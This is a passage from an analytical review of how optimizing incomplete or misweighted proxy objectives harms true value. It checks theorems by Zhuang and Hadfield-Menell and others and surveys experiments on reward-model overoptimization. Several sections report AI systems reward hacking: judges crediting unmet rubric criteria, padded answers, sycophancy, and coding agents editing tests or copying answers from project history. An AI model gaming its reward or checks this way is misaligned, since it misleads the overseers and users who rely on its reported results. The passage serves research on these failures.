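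These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's curved limit violates the third, because lowering an attribute that is already far below zero frees almost no capacity, but the acceptable states still fit in a box. The second condition is the most restrictive. It rules out complements in value, such as the home contractor's care and punctuality. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS called it "an incredibly strong assumption".

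The same reviewer restated Theorem 2 as the claim that going very far must eventually do great harm unless it is possible to go very far without great harm, which is close to a tautology. The restatement is partly fair, since compactness amounts to assuming that all distant states are bad. But the theorem also shows that a robot with an incomplete proxy will reach those states, whichever attributes the human chose and whatever method the robot uses.

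The AI researcher Stuart Russell had earlier argued informally that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very undesirable. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) rejected this remark as an explanation of value fragility, the idea that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values produces a nearly worthless world. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith wrote that he had yet to see the theoretical case worked out rigorously. Theorem 1 proves the first step of Russell's argument, that optimization pushes an omitted variable to an extreme value. Theorem 2 proves the second, that the extreme value is undesirable, but only for worlds that satisfy the compactness condition. The theorems don't establish whether the actual world satisfies it,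 which depends on human values and physical limits.

### Checking the recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example does not fit their theorem. It is a ranking system with four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. They write that it meets the conditions of Theorem 2, and that optimizing any pair of attributes therefore eventually lowers total utility.

The theorem requires a constraint that rises with every attribute, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero. Raising well-being from −5 to −4 reduces its square from 25 to 16, which frees capacity instead of using it. A robot rewarded for revenue and engagement therefore has no reason to push the other two attributes below zero. It leaves them at zero whether their floors are 0, −10 or −1,000, and achieves a total of about 14.1 out of a possible 20. When the floors are negative,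 the conclusion of Theorem 1 also fails, because the omitted attributes stay above their floors.

The loss in this example is thus about 29 percent. It can't become arbitrarily large, because no state allowed by the constraint has a total below −20. Whether the human ends up worse off than she began depends on the starting point. The total falls from 16 to 14.1 if the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, but rises from 12 to 14.1 if they start at 1, 1, 5 and 5, which leaves some capacity unused.

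A different constraint makes the theorem apply. Suppose we raise 2 to the level of each of the four attributes, and the sum of the results may not exceed 128. The best state still has every attribute at 5, for a total of 20. With floors of zero, the robot raises revenue and engagement to just under 6 each, for a total of about 12. With floors of −10, the total is about −8, and with floors of −100 it is about −188.

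Under the sum of squares constraint, harming a community takes up users' attention just as improving it does, so a ranking system that optimizes only revenue gains nothing from harm. Under the exponential constraint, further harm always frees a little more attention for revenue. A real platform might gain revenue by letting well-being fall, but only to a point, because people who are miserable enough stop visiting. The loss would then be limited even if well-being could in principle go much lower.

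### How realistic the assumptions are

The reviewer who objected to separability also thought readers might overlook how much the theorem depends on monotonicity, the assumption that utility, proxy and constraint all rise with every attribute. Without monotonicity, the proof of Theorem 1 fails, as it does for the factory whose output depends on its workers' health.

**The feasible set K is fixed**, so the robot can only divide up what the world already offers and can't invent anything. This assumption is hard to defend for capable AI systems, which people build partly to make more things possible. The direction of the error is unclear, because new technology can leave more for the omitted attributes but can also remove an agent's reason to look after them, as the machine did in the factory. The model also assumes that only the robot changes the world. Another reviewer pointed out that this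 makes one of the paper's remedies, holding every omitted attribute constant, unsuitable for a world where some things, such as trees, grow without the robot.

**Unlimited optimization.** Both theorems describe where the robot ends up, but not how long it takes to get there, a limitation that Neth also stresses. If the exponential example starts at (−1, 1), true utility is −3.1. It rises to −2 at (0, 0) and returns to −3.1 at (1, −1). A robot that stopped halfway would only have helped the human. The model also has no other agent that could resist the robot. Carlsmith notes that most discussions of value fragility share this feature. Many people expect a balance of power to reduce the danger, but he has not seen a very strong argument for why it would.

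One reviewer rejected the set-up because it assumes an AI system that can perform arbitrary tasks, which no system could do in 2020. The reviewer argued that engineers design each system for a limited purpose and test its objective before using it. This objection is much weaker now that developers sell the same language model for writing software, answering questions and running errands online. Testing remains a safeguard, but OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy shows that tests can miss an attribute nobody has thought to track.

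**Low floors.** Whether a floor is high or low depends on how badly off the principal is near it. Suppose x and y in the 100-hour example are worth their natural logarithms instead of their square roots. An even split is then worth 7.8. If y cannot fall below one hour, the agent leaves the principal with 4.6. If the floor is a hundredth of an hour, she has about 0, and if it is a ten-thousandth, she has −4.6. Her total value falls without limit as the floor approaches zero.

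Neth objects that the compactness assumption rules out every utility function with a worst possible value. If no state can be worse than some level m, then the set of states worth at least m includes every state the budget allows. That set has no lower bound, so it is not compact. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad the world can get therefore cannot apply Theorem 2. Even a limited loss can be terrible, though, such as extinction if the omitted attribute is human survival.

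**Fixed values.** The model assumes that the human has one unchanging utility function, which assigns a number to every state. One reviewer doubted that human preferences over broad tasks can take this form, since people often have several goals and cannot rank every pair of outcomes. In such cases, it may be unclear whether the robot has made things worse. The theorem doesn't depend on the units of utility, however. Neth shows that multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant preserves compactness.

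The human also doesn't have to know her utility function for the robot to harm her. That knowledge matters for the paper's remedies, because some of them require her to identify the attributes she is most sensitive to at each moment. A reviewer objected that someone who knew her true utility function could simply give it to the robot.

**The proxy ignores some attributes entirely.** It gives them a weight of exactly zero, and the robot has learned nothing about them from any other source. Language models do absorb some human values from text, and in the exponential example even a small weight on the omitted attribute makes a large difference. Suppose the robot maximizes −e^(−s₁) − 0.01e^(−s₂), which gives the second attribute a hundredth of its proper weight. It stops at about (2.3, −2.3), where true utility is −10.1, however low the floor is. This is about five times as bad as the best state,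 but the loss is no longer unlimited.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can include every attribute the principal values, and rise with each of them, but still lead to a disastrous state if it trades them off wrongly. They show only that such proxies exist, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. By contrast, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, provided the theorem's conditions hold.

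## Objectives that count every attribute but weight them wrongly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns proxies that ignore some attribute completely, but many real measures respond at least slightly to most of what matters. For example, users who rate a chatbot's answers give some credit for accuracy, even though they also reward flattery. Such a proxy may include every attribute the principal cares about and still weight them very differently than the principal does.

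### The angle between a measure and its purpose

In 1992, George Baker showed that a bonus distorts an agent's work when the measure behind it is only loosely related to what the principal wants. A simple model gives the size of the loss. The agent chooses a list of efforts, e = (e₁, …, eₙ), at a cost of ½(e₁² + … + eₙ²), or ½|e|² for short. The principal gains

f·e = f₁e₁ + … + fₙeₙ

where fᵢ is the value to her of a unit of effort on attribute i. She cannot pay for this value directly. Instead, she pays b for each unit of a measure, g·e, where gᵢ is the measure's response to the same unit of effort.

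The agent sets each effort at eᵢ = bgᵢ. The pay rate therefore determines how hard he works, and the measure determines what he works on. The joint surplus is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², which is highest when b = f·g/|g|². At that rate it equals

½(f·g)²/|g|² = ½|f|² cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows. If the principal could pay for value itself, the surplus would be ½|f|², so cos²θ is the share of the possible surplus that the measure can deliver. The accounting researchers Feltham and Xie derived the surplus in 1994, in a version that allows for measurement error, and Baker later proposed the cosine as a gauge of how well a measure fits its purpose. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, connects the two results.

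An omitted attribute has a zero entry in g. The table shows the share of the possible surplus when effort on every attribute is equally valuable.

| Response of the measure | 2 attributes | 100 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| First attribute only | 50% | 1% |
| First fully, the others at a tenth of its strength | 60% | 60% |
| First fully, the others at half its strength | 90% | 99% |
| All equally | 100% | 100% |

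With a hundred attributes, a faint response to the other 99 raises the share from 1 percent to 60 percent, because the faint responses add up. The principal has to pay a rate of about 5.5 to use them, and the agent then puts 5.5 times the ideal effort into the first attribute and about half the ideal effort into each of the others. Measurement error would make such a high rate costly for an agent who dislikes risk.

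A measure can also respond to something worthless. If a test score rises equally with teaching and cheating, but only teaching has value, the angle between the score's weights and the true weights is 45 degrees, and half the surplus is lost. The loss is the same when a measure omits one of two equally valuable attributes.

The principal can set the pay rate to zero, as in the multitask model, so even the 99 percent loss consists entirely of missed gains. In this model, effort on one attribute doesn't make effort on another harder, and the agent would not have worked on the unmeasured attributes anyway.

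The cosine formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Budde considers two tasks that make each other easier, where the principal values only the first but the measure counts both equally. If the tasks were independent, this measure would yield half the possible surplus. In Budde's example it yields three-quarters, because the agent should do some of the second task anyway to make the first easier. Budde also finds that if the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, the principal does better with this distorted measure than with one that matches the principal's aims perfectly and has the same signal-to-noise ratio.

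### Proxies outside the theorem

Neth points out that dropping attributes is only one way to simplify a goal. A principal who values the weighted sum αx + βy, but does not know the weights, might use x + y instead. Another might care about x but reward y because the two have tended to rise together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model directly covers only what Neth calls subset proxies, which depend on some of the principal's attributes and ignore the rest. Neth considers this a limitation but still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, since people often cannot measure everything they value.

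Theorem 1 extends to the principal who rewards y in place of x, because its proof requires the proxy to rise with y but doesn't require the principal to value y. If x and y share a budget, a robot that maximizes y will push x to its minimum, no matter how closely the two were correlated in the past. The theorem does not extend to the proxy x + y, because that proxy includes every attribute.

Neth also proposes two replacements for the compactness condition, neither of which requires that true utility can fall without limit. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce a best state, because it sends all the omitted attributes to their floors. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor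 is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave the principal worse off than she began.

Neth's curved budget, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, shows the difference between Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. When true utility is x + y and the proxy is x, the robot ends with a true utility of about 4.25, and the best possible is 6.64. Minimal Balance holds, and the loss compared with the best state is about 2.4. Actual Balance also holds if the principal starts at (3, 3), because she ends up about 1.75 worse off, but it fails if she starts at (2, 2), because she ends up about 0.25 better off.

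Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the only other step is Theorem 1. The principal can still apply it by asking whether losing an attribute entirely would leave her worse off than today, whatever she got in return. But both conditions are about omitted attributes, so she can't use them to judge a proxy that includes every attribute with the wrong weights.

### How bad a proxy can be when it rises with everything

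In one part of *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross and colleagues suppose that training has made an agent care about every attribute people care about. The agent's objective is then a "tradeoff proxy", which rises with each of these attributes but may trade one for another at different rates from the human's.

Such an agent ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. By Theorem 6.1, when the feasible set is bounded, some tradeoff proxy will bring true utility down to a given level or below, however the agent optimizes, if and only if some state on the frontier has true utility at or below that level. So the worst outcome a tradeoff proxy can cause is the frontier state with the lowest true utility.

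In the 100-hour example, where true utility is √x + √y, the frontier contains every split that uses all the hours. Its worst points are (100, 0) and (0, 100), each with a true utility of 10. The proxy x + 0.5y leads the agent to (100, 0), because an hour of x always adds more to the proxy than an hour of y. Giving y half weight has the same result here as leaving it out. The proxy √x + 0.5√y also gives y half weight, but it leads to (80, 20), the same split that Wang and Huang's formula gives at λ = 0.5. That split leaves the principal with about 5 percent less utility than the best one.

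The difference is that the second proxy, like the principal, values each further unit of an attribute less than the one before. In the exponential example used for the omission theorem, a proxy that kept the exponential form limited the loss even with a hundredth of the proper weight on the second attribute. The linear proxy s₁ + 0.5s₂ gives that attribute far more weight but still drives it to its floor, just as omitting it would.

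The loss from wrong weights also depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose true utility is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, with the weights reversed. If the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and neither attribute can be negative, the agent chooses (0, 5) when the best state is (5, 0), and true utility is half what it could be. Under Neth's curved budget, where extreme states use up more of the budget, the same mistake lowers true utility by about 10 percent.

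Cross and colleagues also ask when a tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic, meaning that it leads to the worst state in the feasible set. This is possible, for some choice of human values and proxy, only if the feasible set contains a state that cannot be ranked against any other without weighing attributes against each other, because every other state is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other.

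Suppose the possible states (x, y) form a rhombus with corners at (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4). If true utility is x + 2y, the best state is (0, 10), worth 20, and the worst is (10, 0), worth 10. The proxy 2x + y also rises with both attributes, but it is highest at (10, 0), so maximizing it selects the worst state.

Cross and colleagues call such shapes "not terribly natural" without elaborating. One reason is that people can usually waste things. Someone at (10, 0) could normally throw away a unit of x and reach (9, 0), which is worse, so (10, 0) would not be the worst state. This is impossible in the rhombus, because reducing x from that corner requires gaining some y. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which allows waste, the worst state has every attribute at its floor. Optimizing a tradeoff proxy never leads there if any better state is feasible.

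The opposite extreme is a feasible set in which no tradeoff proxy does any harm, such as a rectangle, where every attribute can reach its maximum at once. Cross and colleagues consider such sets equally unnatural. Most real cases probably fall in between, where an agent can reach a bad state but not the worst one. In their restaurant example, an agent has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. It can still choose to serve as many meals as possible with the cheapest ingredients, sacrificing satisfaction completely.

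Cross and colleagues suggest that the chance of getting a harmful proxy might depend on how strongly training favours simple functions. The straight-line proxies above are weighted sums, which are about the simplest formulas that count every attribute.

### Four equal attributes, two of them evaluated

In Wang and Huang's version of the multitask model, the weights are wrong because the evaluation partly overrides the goals the agent learned in training. The parameter λ measures how much it overrides them.

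Wang and Huang start from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny. The axioms are that quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation does not capture all of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. They also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of qualities, and that effort on each quality has diminishing returns.

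Proposition 1, their result that distortion is inevitable, compares the agent's weight on each attribute with the principal's. Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for an evaluated attribute

Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an omitted attribute

The index is always lowest for the omitted attributes, so an agent with a fixed budget moves effort away from them. Since there is only one best division of effort, any other division gives the principal less.

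Suppose there are four equally valuable attributes, two of them evaluated, with every w and r equal to 1 and λ equal to 0.5. Effort e on an attribute produces quality √e. The index is 1 for the evaluated attributes and 0.5 for the others. With this production function, effort is proportional to the square of the agent's weight, so the shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, when the ideal is 0.25 each. True value is

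2√0.4 + 2√0.1 ≈ 1.90

The best possible value is 2. The omitted attributes receive 60 percent less effort, but the principal loses only about 5 percent of the value. Near the ideal split, an hour adds almost the same value wherever the agent spends it, so moderate mistakes reduce the value only slightly.

Unavoidable distortion can thus be small, but it grows as the evaluation has more influence. At λ = 0.9 the loss is about 23 percent, and it approaches 29 percent as λ approaches 1. The loss would also be larger if the attributes were complements in value. With the same shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the principal would lose 36 percent if the four qualities were multiplied instead of added.

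Wang and Huang recommend calculating the index before deployment to predict which attributes a system will neglect. They apply it to sycophancy, where the evaluation counts accuracy but gives it too little weight relative to user satisfaction, because human raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake.

The index is useful for comparing equally valuable attributes that are equally easy to produce. Its absolute level is less informative than Wang and Huang claim. They state that an evaluated attribute gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the example the index is exactly 1, yet the evaluated attributes get 0.4 instead of 0.25. Lowering r to 0.8 would reduce their index to 0.9, but they would still get too much, at 0.38. The developer also has to list the omitted attributes and estimate their value, which she cannot do for attributes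 she hasn't thought of.

### Whether more tools mean less oversight

Wang and Huang argue that distortion gets worse when AI systems use many tools. A fifth axiom states that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that some fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the output of one tool is suitable as input to the next. With T tools, the number of dimensions is at least

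N = T + αT(T − 1)/2

If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who runs five tests per tool covers 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. More generally, coverage tends to zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools (Proposition 2). Wang and Huang consider faster growth in spending unsustainable because each new tool costs about the same to connect but more than the last to test against all the existing tools.

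The arithmetic is correct, but α may not stay fixed. If each new tool interacts with only about ten others, however many there are, the number of dimensions and the work of testing them both grow in proportion to the number of tools.

Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion grows without bound as coverage falls. They rely on Proposition 1, but it shows only that some loss exists, not that the loss grows. The table extends the example with equal attributes and λ = 0.5 to other levels of coverage. In the middle column, each evaluated attribute keeps a reward weight of 1. In the last column, the total reward weight stays the same, so it is spread over fewer attributes as coverage falls.

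| Share of attributes evaluated | Loss with fixed weight per attribute | Loss with fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 33% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

In the middle column, the loss eventually shrinks, because an agent that is evaluated on almost nothing mostly follows the goals it learned in training. In the last column, the agent puts nearly all its effort into a few attributes, and the loss approaches 100 percent. Low coverage is therefore dangerous when developers very strongly reward the few things they can measure.

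Instead of counting dimensions, a developer might score the finished result with a single overall judgment. Wang and Huang reply that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves almost everything else uncontrolled. But Baker's measure is also one number, and if it weights all hundred attributes in the right proportions, the angle is zero and the agent divides his effort perfectly. An overall score fails when its weights are wrong or the judge cannot see some of the damage, and both can happen with any number of tools.

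Wang and Huang propose an experiment that would help settle the matter by giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

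## How strong optimization must be before the omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes unlimited optimization, but real systems stop earlier. How early an agent has to stop to avoid doing harm depends on the errors in the proxy and how easily the agent finds them.

### One wrong value at a railway junction

Cross and colleagues study proxies that match people's values in almost every case. In their railway example, two trains approach a junction, and an agent sets two switches. The agent assigns the same value as people do to three of the four possible combinations of switch settings.

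| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent's training guarantees only that its values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of all possible states. If there are N states and people consider none of them perfect, an error in a single state is enough for some proxy to lead the agent to the worst state, and the guarantee allows such an error whenever β is at least 1/N. With ten switches, the guarantee would have to rule out an error in any of the 1,024 settings.

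Perfect states make the test easier to pass safely, because no state can score higher than they do. A proxy that is certain to lead to the worst state must therefore undervalue every perfect state and overvalue the worst one. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the proxy must misvalue at least 101 of them all. This result requires people to assign at least three different values to the states.

When the states form a continuous space, no such test is strict enough, because someone could construct a proxy that matches people's values except for a thin spike at the worst state, however small the permitted rate of disagreement. Cross and colleagues admit that this proxy is not very natural, and its existence is not evidence that training would find it.

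The harm also depends on optimization pressure. One of their optimizer models starts with a probability p(x) for each state. At pressure k, it multiplies each probability by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the proxy's value for the state, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows the results of this rule for the junction when all four settings start out equally likely, and when the crash starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three are equally likely.

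| Pressure k | Average value to people, crash starts at 1 in 4 | Average value to people, crash starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The proxy's average rises with k in both columns. Under this rule, the average of any quality q changes with pressure at a rate equal to a covariance:

d(average of q)/dk = Cov(q, g)

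The covariance is positive when, among the states the agent currently reaches, those that score higher on the proxy tend to have more of q. At the start it is about −0.01 in the first column and 0.04 in the second. An unrewarded quality can therefore improve for a long time and then collapse once high-proxy states that were rare become common. For the same reason, the overall rate of disagreement is a poor guide to safety. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that, for language models, a proxy's accuracy among the best responses matters more than its average error.

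A small error in the proxy can also do great harm if the agent can keep repeating the step it overvalues. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a cycle with a long wait, an unpleasant step worth −1 and then a valuable goal. If the wait averages 1,000 turns and the goal is worth 100, repeating the whole cycle earns about 0.1 per turn. But if the proxy gives the unpleasant step a value of 5, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying at that step forever, and its true reward is −1 per turn, the worst possible average. Reward models that learn from human choices can make this mistake, because people often choose a step for what it leads to.

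### How much a safe objective must convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent about her preferences. Her true reward, r*, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. She gives the agent a proxy, r̂, before it learns how the world works. Once it has learned this, the agent chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

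They compare the agent's results with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best expected true reward from an agent that understands the world but maximizes a reward function containing no information about the designer's preferences. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might change the world beyond recognition.

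Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V₀ is well above V̄. They call the agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold, V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. Depending on the threshold, "catastrophic" can therefore cover anything from a ruined world to a result slightly worse than an untrained network's.

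Their Theorem 1 states that, to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about r*:

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]. The number p describes how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. The highest such probability is p.

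If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. The factor 1/p is large because a safe outcome is no use if the agent cannot reach it, so the designer in effect has to list many alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one possible future might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. But D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to describe that outcome fully. With V† at 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

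The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Theorem 2 relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues expect p to stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if the groups were very broad, such as all futures in which the power stays on, an agent could often reach an outcome in one. With p at 0.5, the bound in the example would fall to 8 bits.

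Two further assumptions are that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, and that she fixes the proxy in advance. The gap between V₀ and V̄ is also an assumption, plausible where doing nothing leaves the world tolerable, as with an electricity grid that people already run safely. Marklund and colleagues note that most deployed models have fixed parameters and do not explicitly maximize a reward, and they leave open when such models are safe.

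Their Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law, shows that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some limited but positive level of pressure give an expected true reward above V₀, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise has no covariance with true value, so slight pressure towards the proxy raises the true reward. The theorem does not give a safe level of pressure or guarantee that every proxy has one above zero. In the first column of the railway table, for example, any pressure does harm.

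### Scores that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of this effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

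They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold scores followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from its initial ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Between the peak and the return to the starting level, more optimization lowers the gold score, but the model still scores higher than it did at the start.

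The best-of-n formula, based on experiments with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. The decline was gentler with larger reward models. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward models' training data, and see a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes. Their gold model is a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment misses any harm that the gold model cannot detect.

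*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization brings no further gain. Doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 100,000 to 10 billion.

Newer experiments use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks in each answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks with both that judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 percent.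 All six of their ordinary training runs declined after a peak.

| Model size (parameters) | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues found that performance declined first on criteria that required real content, such as comparing ideas or explaining limitations. Randomly leaving some criteria out of the reward at each step slowed the decline but did not stop it.

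Two problems contribute to these falling scores. The judge can credit an answer with meeting rubric criteria that it doesn't meet, and the rubric can leave things out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

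The problem of omission remained even with the strong judge. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original, on 78.4 percent of prompts. Answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This resembles what the multitask model predicts when attributes compete, but all the judges were AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational.

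### How soon the decline begins

Harm can begin after very little optimization. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained for 476 steps. Its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 44 percent at step 30 and 33 percent at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

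In other cases, the harm takes longer to appear or never does. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which researchers planted eight known biases in judge models. Training began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. It took longer to find biases that were less closely related to the task.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews research showing that true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks every answer correctly, and stronger optimization does no harm. Overall performance can also hide damage to one quality, as in *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots that get better at their task while one kind of failure becomes more common.

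### Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

Developers often train coding agents by rewarding code that passes automated tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that these tests are easy to produce and run in large numbers but can accept wrong solutions, reject right ones, or let agents cheat. While developers were building the training system in *LEGO-RL* (2026), agents took shortcuts such as editing the tests or finding the answer in a project's history. Measured rates of these shortcuts ranged from about 2 to 20 percent before the developers added defences.

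It is less clear whether the code also becomes harder to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that agents' code makes later changes harder in ways that current benchmarks miss. But it compares agents with people, and the difference could come from something other than the reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving code quality, notes that none of the leading methods it highlights has reported results for qualities the method did not target. METR's comparison of Claude models suggests that quality need not fall as agents pass more tests.

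When developers reward quality instead, correctness can suffer. In one experiment that the review covers, a model learned to write Java in each user's style. Its style score rose from 46.3 to 66.2, while the share of problems it solved fell from 30.5 to 26.2 percent. Another system, trained only on a measure of code quality, produced empty code or comments, which scored well because they contained nothing to criticize.

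Other qualities improve together. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares agents given equal amounts of training from the same starting point. Agents rewarded only for correct repairs solved 39.6 percent of tasks, and the checks they wrote had a precision of 28.5 percent. Agents also rewarded for good checks solved 43.0 percent, and their checks had a precision of 41.7 percent. Leaving checks out of the reward therefore led to fewer correct repairs as well as worse checks. But once checks are rewarded, there is also a tradeoff between the two. Reducing the weight on correctness raised precision slightly, to 43.2 percent, and cut the share of tasks solved to 38.9 percent.

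### Safety after training on mathematics and code

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an unrewarded quality can hold steady. It compares Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct mathematics or code. On five sets of harmful requests, the average harmfulness score fell by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4. The score rose by 0.83 in models trained instead to imitate example solutions.

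Their explanation uses the same rule as the railway table, with the starting model as p(x) and correctness as g(x). If safe behaviour and correct answers are independent in the starting model, rewarding correctness leaves average safety unchanged, however strong the optimization. If they are not independent, the change in average safety depends on their covariance.

The average stayed steady, but individual models changed in different directions. On the largest set, of 1,000 requests, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell from 63 to 38 percent after one form of training. For a 32-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well, it rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent. Independence therefore fits the average better than it fits each model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also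 warns that such training may make models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers. Cho and colleagues stopped their training runs early and penalized movement away from the starting model, so their results provide little evidence about what heavier optimization would do.

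## Growing resources as a challenge to the theorem

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, has observed that since the Industrial Revolution people seem to have used more and more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. He offered this as a reason to doubt the first part of Christiano's story, in which society goes wrong by pursuing whatever it can measure. The observation also challenges the application of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to whole economies.

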